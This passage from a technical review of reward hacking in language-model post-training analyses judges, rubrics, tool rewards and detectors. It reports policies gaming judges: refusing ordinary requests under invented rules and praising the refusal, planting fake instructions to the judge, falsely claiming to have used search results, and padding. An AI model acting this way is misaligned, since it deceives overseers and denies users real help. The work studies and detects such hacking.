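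Training on the discriminator's score alone led to little cheating but also little improvement. That run gave no reward for passing the test, so training did not encourage the policy to rewrite it. The accuracy result matters more for open-ended work, because a wrong solution can look just like a demonstration, and the discriminator would have to work out the right answer itself to tell them apart. In the bug-fixing experiment, too, the policy learned to make small edits without learning to make correct ones. This may not always happen, since Damani and colleagues mention an earlier adversarial method, RARO, that achieved strong results without a task-specific check. But with nothing else to check the advice to the accountant, a policy could learn to sound like an experienced career adviser while still assuming that the nursing course takes one year.

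### Carrying judgment over from checkable tasks

A judge may be able to learn general habits, such as looking for steps that don't follow, from checkable tasks. Moonshot AI relied on this when training its model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, then acts as its own critic, ranking them by comparing pairs against rubrics. The critic first learned from preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on K2's newest attempts at tasks with checkable results.

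One good reason to keep updating a critic is that a fixed judge can miss more errors when the model it grades is stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Cui and colleagues found the same kind of decline in frozen process judges for math. But K2's critic is updated only on checkable tasks, and math results won't reveal whether it overrates reassuring career advice.

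Moonshot states that the updates ground the critic's subjective judgments and improve K2 in areas such as creative writing, but its account of the method doesn't include a comparison with a critic trained without them. K2's overall benchmark scores can't show whether the updates helped either, because the same training also used human-written rubrics, preference data and many checkable tasks.

The best evidence for transfer comes only from tasks that have right answers. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes JudgeRLVR, in which researchers trained a judge on mathematics using only whether each solution was correct. The judge also worked on code, logic and general reasoning, where it did better than judges trained with rewards specific to those fields. The paper's explanation is that a right-or-wrong signal contains nothing specific to mathematics,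 so what the judge learns from it applies elsewhere. That is plausible for logic puzzles but less so for the accountant, whose options differ in risk, income and satisfaction and aren't simply right or wrong.

Creative writing gives some reason for doubt. In *LitBench* (2025), much smaller models trained on people's preferences between stories predicted those preferences better than the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), models judged which of two stories was more creative. Every post-trained judge failed a basic competence check that both original base models passed. Neither result isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks, and the first concerns a model from early 2025. But the results suggest that general ability doesn't automatically bring skill at judging stories, and that direct human judgments can help, as they have for graders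 of mathematical proofs.

How well training on checkable tasks transfers probably depends on which part of the work the judge is assessing. In the water-pipe report, a judge trained on mathematics might catch a cost total that doesn't add up or a recommendation that contradicts the report's figures, but that training would have taught it nothing about how much disruption residents will tolerate. To measure the difference, researchers would need to compare expert grades of such reports with grades from two copies of the same judge, only one of which had further training on checkable tasks. None of these studies makes that comparison.

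## Model judges and rubrics tested by a stronger judge

Few researchers can afford to have experts grade thousands of water-pipe reports, so they often use a stronger model judge instead. They train a policy on a cheap judge's scores and have the stronger judge grade its outputs from time to time. The stronger judge's grades serve as the reference score. If those grades fall while the cheap judge's scores rise, that suggests hacking. The stronger judge's price keeps researchers from training on it directly. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) paid about 20 times as much per token for their stronger judge as for their cheap one.

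### How the reference score rises and falls

Many later studies follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its reference judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy judges on these choices, then optimized policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

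Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so that a larger d means the policy has moved further. The gain in the reference score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α sets how fast the reference score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. Their values differ between the two methods. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 in reinforcement learning. The reference score then peaks at d = 2.7, with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero at d = 7.4. Under this formula, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak for any α and β.

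Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy judges had a smaller β. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the policy stopped sooner along the same curve and the curve was no higher, though Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the training settings.

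They also calculated the effect of splitting the training into k rounds and training a new proxy on fresh reference labels for each. The final gain would rise by βd ln k. In the example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from zero to 5.1. The calculation assumes that the fourth round is as productive as the first, which is probably too optimistic, but it supports PRIME's idea of retraining the judge as the policy changes.

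How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so moving beyond a KL divergence of 7.6 can't raise the limit. With 100 times as many comparisons, the limit is only 27% higher. The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of all the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real judges do generalize, but a curve of this shape still fitted the experiments of Aouad and colleagues closely. They tested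 it with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting answers according to their scores, not with reinforcement learning.

Both sets of curves describe the effects of judges' mistakes but don't cover policies that manipulate the judges. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

### When the policy fools both judges

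In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with modern judges. The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen judges to predict these scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. The policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,200 steps.

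When the judges didn't reason, nearly all the policies eventually got the maximum score from their own judge while the reference score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score rose along with the proxy, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained this way and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused an ordinary request, claimed that a rule forbade it, invented the text of that rule, marked its answer as finished, and then added a passage praising the refusal as correct. The accountant would have received no advice, and the reference judge would probably have given the reply a high score.

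The researchers had seen some of these tricks in earlier tests, so the reference judge's instructions already contained rules against them. Even after they added rules aimed at this pattern, the judge missed it. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. In creative writing it scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%.

The judge's accuracy in ordinary tests did not predict any of this:

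| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge (maximum 100) | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, first trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, first trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

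The reference score rose only when the training judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. A likely explanation is that the training judge learned the reference judge's weaknesses too, so a policy that exploited one judge also exploited the other. The reference judge therefore could not anchor the feedback against this exploit.

These experiments weaken the two-judge design when both scores rise, because the policy may have improved or may have found a weakness that the judges share. A reference score that falls while the proxy rises is still good evidence of hacking. Using a reference judge from another developer should help, but GPT-4.1 was not a strong test of this because it also comes from OpenAI. The sudden jump late in training was also a warning, like the jump to a perfect reward in Karpathy's story. But the researchers found the problem by reading outputs. Reading a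 few is enough to notice that a model is refusing to write essays, but subtler exploits would take much more reading.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A judge that gives a single overall score can have all kinds of reasons for it, whereas a rubric limits it to the listed criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics for finished outputs from rubrics for intermediate steps, and the experiments here use the first kind. For a prompt x and an answer y, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

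$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Here is a small rubric for the accountant's question, applied to two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
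|---|---|---|---|
| Says how long nursing training takes | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Compares the accountant's present and future pay | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests talking to a working nurse | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

Answer A gets 0.65 even if it says that a three-year course takes one year. If the criterion were "says that the local nursing course takes three years", the answer would lose half the total weight for that mistake. The second wording is a partial anchor because it puts a fact from outside the judge into the reward, while the first only directs the judge's attention.

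Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on reference answers, whereas Vanguard's rubric came from experts' comments. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 medical or 20,000 science prompts. Their best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. Its relative improvement over a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

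In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which gives some idea of where the improvement comes from:

| What the judge had when it set the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
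| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Writing the rubric from a reference answer added 3.9 percentage points over writing it without one, so outside information did help. But a rubric written without a reference answer already added 8.1 points over plain scoring. That gain may come from the judge grading better when it has a list of criteria. It may also arise because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so training on any rubric teaches a policy to write the kind of answer that rubrics favor.

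GPT-4o-mini both set the rewards and graded HealthBench in these experiments, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. That objection doesn't apply to GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was smaller.

### Wrong credit from a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, later tested whether policies exploit GPT-4o-mini. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b. Three reference judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers on the same rubrics but were not used in training.

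To track the hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier, and measured what share of them, by weight, all three reference judges rejected. This is a cautious measure, because a criterion that only two of the three reject doesn't add to the share.

| | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference judges before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
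| Agreement before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria on the untrained policy's medical answers. Among its new credits during training, the share that were wrong rose from 39% to nearly two thirds. Newly credited criteria are probably borderline ones, on which any judge makes more mistakes. That could explain why the share started so high, but not why it rose. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine.

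On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each setup had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

The researchers had a model sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause, and found three types of roughly equal size:

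- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A judge might credit "gives the length and cost of the course" to an answer that gives only the cost.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer left unsaid. It might infer from general remarks about budgeting that the answer had warned about lost salary.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point, such as mentioning nurses' pay without comparing it with the accountant's.

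gpt-oss-120b made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore reduced the problem without changing its character. The mix also barely changed during training, so the policies seem to have done more of what already worked instead of inventing new tricks. All three types are hard to notice in a single answer, unlike the fake refusals that Liu and colleagues found.

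### A warning signal without a second judge

Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric C into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers o to each prompt x, and calculated the average over all of them of

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\Big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\Big]$$

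where |o| is the number of tokens in the answer. The value is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric in view is less probable without it. Suppose the average log probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.3. If training moves it to −0.1, the policy now writes without the rubric almost what it would write with it.

In all four runs, this gap closely followed the reference judges' score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint every time, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. A developer who can't afford a stronger judge could therefore stop when the gap stops closing.

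The signal works because the policy does not optimize it, and nothing suggests that it would still work as a reward. It also depends on the assumption that an answer written to satisfy the rubric is a good answer.

### When the rubric leaves things out

That assumption failed even with the stronger training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the three reference judges pairs of medical answers, one from the starting model and one from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

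The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training with the better judge raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by about 1. Training with GPT-4o-mini lowered overall quality by 2.26 points, so the better judge roughly halved the loss. In science, it cut the loss from 1.65 points to 0.31.

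The weighting of the rubrics may be one reason. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on avoiding something undesirable or on being correct. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

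A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer on changing careers should mention, but will find it much harder to list every way an answer could mislead. The rubric might include a criterion against false claims, but the judge would still need to know which claims are false.

The log-probability gap did not reveal this problem. It kept closing until the end of the run with gpt-oss-120b, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. HealthBench did not reveal it either, probably because about three quarters of its own weight is for things a response should include.

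The judges without rubrics could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the reference judges agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as people agree with one another, but that doesn't validate the judges' overall preferences. They may be biased against long answers. That explanation is less convincing because rated correctness also fell and false claims rose, although these measures come from models too. A developer who already has a stronger judge can easily run it a second time without the rubric, and a disagreement as large as this one is a good reason to have experts read some answers.

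### Which flaw a policy finds first

Judges have many flaws, and a policy exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first by multiplying two numbers that developers can measure before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

A trick earns about $N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$ rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them that contain the trick, and FPR is the rate at which the judge accepts the trick as correct. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1.2% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.8. The policy is therefore predicted to exploit the first trick, even though the judge accepts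 it at only a third of the rate.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems, and a model judge compared its answers with the known ones. The 14 tricks included nearly empty answers, gibberish, bare assertions that the answer is correct, fake instructions to the judge, and solution openings with no solution after them. The 36 main runs used seven judges, and the policy began exploiting a trick in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in six of the 12, and the most frequent trick was exploited first in two.

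They then did six runs in which the two factors predicted different tricks, and exposure predicted the right one in all six. In four more runs, they blocked one trick and predicted which would replace it, and exposure predicted correctly in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall, so the trick gained little advantage.

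The judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's answers and another on 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the first in all three runs and the second in only one, because the first judge accepted more of the tricks that the policies happened to produce.

Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, where most legitimate attempts fail. On these problems, an accepted trick is one of the few rewarded answers in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The copied programs in *Kevin* benefited in the same way. A judge's errors therefore do the most damage on the tasks where its dense feedback could help most.

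The untrained policy produced these tricks in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning the policy on examples, with each trick making up 0.3% to 4% of the data. Runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The formula may matter more for rubrics, because almost any untrained model will sometimes meet only half of a two-part criterion. The frequency is therefore high from the start, and how bad the problem gets depends on how often the judge accepts such answers. These experiments didn't test the formula on open-ended tasks, but a developer could estimate both the frequency and the acceptance rate by having a stronger judge check a few thousand answers before training.

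### Planting a known bias

With real judges, researchers rarely know exactly when hacking starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, rewards an answer with

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, b is 1 if the answer has a particular irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. Because the researchers record both parts, they can see when the policy starts chasing the bonus. They planted four biases in each of two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, and a 4-billion-parameter policy exploited six of the eight.

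The policy found some biases much sooner than others. The researchers compared the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Task | What the planted bias favored | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
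|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, features that accompanied good answers led to hacking sooner. Training makes such features more common anyway, so the policy receives the bonus more often. There were only six runs, but this explanation fits the exposure formula, in which frequent behaviors come first. It also means the earliest exploits may look like good behavior.

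Planted biases can make a policy worse. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bias, but fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the planted bonus for self-praise.

CHERRL is most useful for testing detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs without access to the clean scores and compares early answers with late ones. It came within 16 steps of the true start of hacking in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. A detector that passes a test with one planted bias might also miss the mixture of biases in a real judge. It might miss problems that occur even when the judge applies the rubric correctly, such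 as the missing criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics.

### Changing the rubric to make it harder to exploit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues use a random part of the rubric at each training step. With a rubric of ten criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, the judge's scores on five criteria count at one step, and its scores on a different five count the next time the prompt appears. All rollouts in a group share the same five, so GRPO can still compare them. The dropout is meant to make a shortcut for one criterion less dependable than writing a good answer.

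They trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Test | Dropout rate | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
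| Science (ResearchQA) | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science (ResearchQA) | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the late average by up to 7 percentage points in science and, with a smaller policy, by up to 3 in medicine. It did not stop the decline. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. A developer who stopped the science run without dropout at its peak, around step 200, would have had a policy that scored about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop, or as extra protection alongside a stopping rule. Each setting had only one run.

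Some of the paper's mathematics suggests why the effect is limited. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies every answer's expected advantage by 1 − f, so the ratio of wrong credit to deserved credit stays the same on average. Dropout's only other effect is to add noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. It would barely affect a policy that half-meets many criteria at once. As with Wilson and colleagues' length rule, averaging does not remove an error that consistently favors the same kind of answer.

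Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria measure the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. So Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

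Other methods change what the rubric contains. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts and can be combined with dropout. Some researchers instead update rubrics during training, for example by comparing pairs of answers to find criteria that the current rubric lacks. The reason for updating them is the same as for retraining a process judge as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such updates as a next step, along with more criteria that penalize faults.

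Updating the rubric can add missing criteria, which dropout can't. If long answers with false claims start to win, a new criterion can penalize them. But a model has to detect the fault before it can write that criterion. gpt-oss-120b kept approving the fake refusals even when its instructions warned against them, so it could hardly have written a useful criterion from those answers on its own. New criteria are more likely to help when they draw on information the training judge lacks, such as an expert's reading of recent answers or the nursing school's actual course length.

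## Tool feedback in training long-horizon agents

A judge that lacks a fact, such as the length of the local nursing course, could look it up. Search engines, databases and code interpreters return information that neither the policy nor the judge wrote, and an agent on a long task may call them hundreds of times. Developers can turn the results into rewards for individual steps. Most experiments that do this also reward a correct final answer, so isolating the tools' contribution takes some work.

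### What a tool can check

A tool can settle some questions outright. A page opens or it doesn't, a program runs or crashes, and a sentence is in a document or isn't. But no tool can settle whether a piece of work was worth doing, or whether a source supports the conclusion that a writer draws from it. The report on the town's water pipes contains both kinds of question:

| Step in the report | What a tool can check | What stays open |
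|---|---|---|
| Finds the town's pipe survey | The page exists and opens | Whether the agent missed a better source |
| Quotes the survey on the age of the pipes | The sentence is on the page | Whether the survey is still accurate |
| States that pipe breaks rose by 12% | The figure appears in the town's records | Whether the figure refers to breaks |
| Adds up the cost of replacement | The arithmetic is right | Whether the assumed prices are realistic |
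| Concludes that replacement is cheaper than repair | Almost nothing | Whether the sources support the conclusion |
| Recommends starting next year | Nothing | Whether the benefit justifies the disruption |

Models already do well on the steps that are easiest to check. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated the citations in research reports from 14 models. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual accuracy. When the models searched more, their factual accuracy fell while the other two scores stayed about the same. A reward for working links would teach these models little, since nearly every rollout in a group would earn it.

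Checking a quotation is much simpler than checking a claim, because a program can do it by matching text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation mistakes in research agents, looks for word-for-word excerpts in the full source document. For other claims, it uses an entailment test, which checks whether the source implies the claim. This test needs a reader, usually another model, which can make the same mistakes as any other judge.

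Some agents list their sources for a whole note instead of for each sentence. The paper treats every sentence in such a note as citing all the listed sources. This leniency is a reasonable way to avoid wrongly marking sentences as unsupported, but a policy trained on such a test could raise its reward by listing more sources.

Checking numbers raises a similar problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares the figures in papers by AI research agents with the results of the agents' own experiments. There can be thousands of results, and many contain the same value for different quantities, so the main difficulty is matching a sentence to the right result. In the water-pipe report, a search for "12%" might find a 12% rise in customer complaints even if pipe breaks didn't rise by that much.

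### Searching without using the results

An agent can also earn its reward by formatting its tool calls properly and answering correctly, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They consider it a greater risk with search than with code, because a program that fails usually produces a visible error, while an unused search result gives no visible sign.

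As a comparison, they retrained an earlier research agent, DeepResearcher, with an additional tool, rewarding only its formatting and final answers. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns titles and short snippets, and only 3.2% to the browser, which extracts information from the pages themselves. In another test, they replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher often carried on anyway, writing that it had found the information.

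Their remedy requires the agent to begin each reasoning step by stating whether the last results were helpful and, if so, citing the ID numbers of the passages it will use. The total reward is the average of three parts:

- The citation reward is +1 if the statement has the right format, agrees with the citations and uses ID numbers that exist. Otherwise it is −1. A short program can check all of this.
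- The perturbation reward tests whether the agent's statement depends on the passages. If the agent called them helpful, the researchers swap the cited text for something unrelated and measure how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and no drop earns nothing.
- The answer reward starts mainly as a model judge's rating of how well the cited passages support the answer. It then shifts towards a comparison with the known answer.

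The weight on the support rating is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})}}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is a running average of the policy's correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, the support rating has 88% of the weight when the policy is right 30% of the time, and 12% when it is right 70% of the time.

The perturbation reward is the most inventive part because it tests the effect of the evidence directly. When the agent calls a set of results unhelpful, the researchers replace one result with a passage that a model wrote to look relevant. The reward rises if the agent then becomes more inclined to call the results helpful. However, this measures only whether the agent recognizes relevant text. The passage need not be true, so an agent that trusted an invented pipe survey would do well on this test.

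The trained agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar test, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. A model judge scored the answers by comparing them with the known ones. The new agent also handled the "content" test properly by marking the results as unhelpful and trying another tool, although this is close to what it had practiced in training.

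Both agents learned from known answers, so the extra rewards probably account for some of the difference. But the new agent was also first fine-tuned on demonstrations from GPT-5, which may have helped. Fine-tuning alone reached only 45.5% and 41.9%. Removing the support rating made training unstable and often caused it to collapse. The experiment shows that tool-based rewards can improve on an outcome reward, but Ma and colleagues don't report a run without known answers, so it doesn't show that they can replace one.

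### Scoring each search

In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, a study from Alibaba, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on factual questions and gave an outcome reward of 1 when the final answer exactly matched the known one. "Non-verifiable" in the title refers only to the individual searches. A process judge scored each search from 0 to 1, using principles such as whether the query was suitable and whether the agent had extracted the right information.

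They combined the two as

$$r_t = \hat{r}_t + r_{\text{out}} - 1$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the judge's score for step t and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the outcome. A step that the judge scores at 0.9 gets +0.9 if the final answer is right and −0.1 if it is wrong. A step that scores 0.2 gets +0.2 or −0.8. No step in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward, but better steps still lose less than worse ones. This preserves some signal on questions that the policy always gets wrong, which the correctness gates for math do not.

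Adding the rewards without this correction lowered average accuracy on three tests from 49.1% to 38.4%. But like other summed step scores, the formula rewards padding with extra steps when the final answer is right. Xu and colleagues limited this by allowing at most two turns for simple questions and three for harder ones. The migration agent makes hundreds of calls, so it would have much more room for padding.

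Across seven tests, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5%, compared with 32.7% for the best model trained on outcomes alone. With 7 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 40.0% against 38.1%. The improvement depended on a judge they trained for the purpose. When they used three existing models as judges instead, every 7-billion-parameter agent did worse than the agents trained on outcomes alone.

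Even the specially trained judge agreed with the reference labels on only 61.3% of steps, in a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases. In one of the paper's examples, the judge missed a factual error. The question was whether King Diamond or Bob Marley came from Europe. The agent described King Diamond as German-born, searched for the literal word "query", and got a page about a Quaker practice. The judge gave the step 1 point out of 6 because of the useless search, but wrote that the agent had correctly identified where both musicians came from, although King Diamond is Danish. The final answer, King Diamond, was still right, so the outcome reward could not reveal the error either.

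The search engine gave the agent text to use but didn't check anything. The gain therefore came from a model judge whose scores were limited by a known answer.

### Giving the judge a search tool

A judge with its own search tool might have found out where King Diamond was born. In Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, the model in training is such a judge. It reads two long answers to a question, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

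$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{correct}} > 0]\;\lambda\, R_{\text{tool}}$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is positive only if the judge picks the right answer, $R_{\text{tool}}$ gives credit for choosing a suitable tool, and λ is a weight, normally 0.5.

Hu and colleagues removed each part separately. Without the tool reward, the judge stopped searching, answered from memory and became less accurate. Without the gate, the judge could earn credit for using tools even when its verdict was wrong, and it searched far too much. Doubling λ made no significant difference as long as the gate remained.

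To create the labels for these verdicts, the researchers had a language model answer each question once with a relevant document and once without it, then labelled the answer written with the document as better. On test pairs made the same way, the 7-billion-parameter judge was right 91.3% of the time. A judge trained on the same 27,000 pairs without tools reached 68.0%. Since both had the same outcome labels, most of that gap probably comes from searching.

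But the search tool may sometimes retrieve the document the better answer was based on. The judge could then simply pick the answer that resembled it. The judge's advantage was much smaller on two public benchmarks with other kinds of pairs. It averaged 78.5% on these, while the best alternative, which had no tools but far more training data, averaged 78.1%.

The judge also chose preferred answers for training other models. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three question-answering tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when a judge without tools made the choices. This is encouraging, but the model learned from a fixed set of choices, so it could not try new answers on the judge and learn which false ones the judge would accept.

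### Checking the claim most likely to be wrong

Looking up every claim in a long report takes many searches, and a judge that chooses when to search may look up the wrong claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to choose what to check. The policy writes a short biography, the critic names a claim it predicts is false, and an outside tool compares that claim with Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0 if the claim is false, and the rewards are swapped if it is true.

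The reasoning behind this starts from a strict standard, under which an output is good only if it satisfies every criterion. That is the same as satisfying the criterion it is most likely to fail, so the researchers write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a, c)\big]$$

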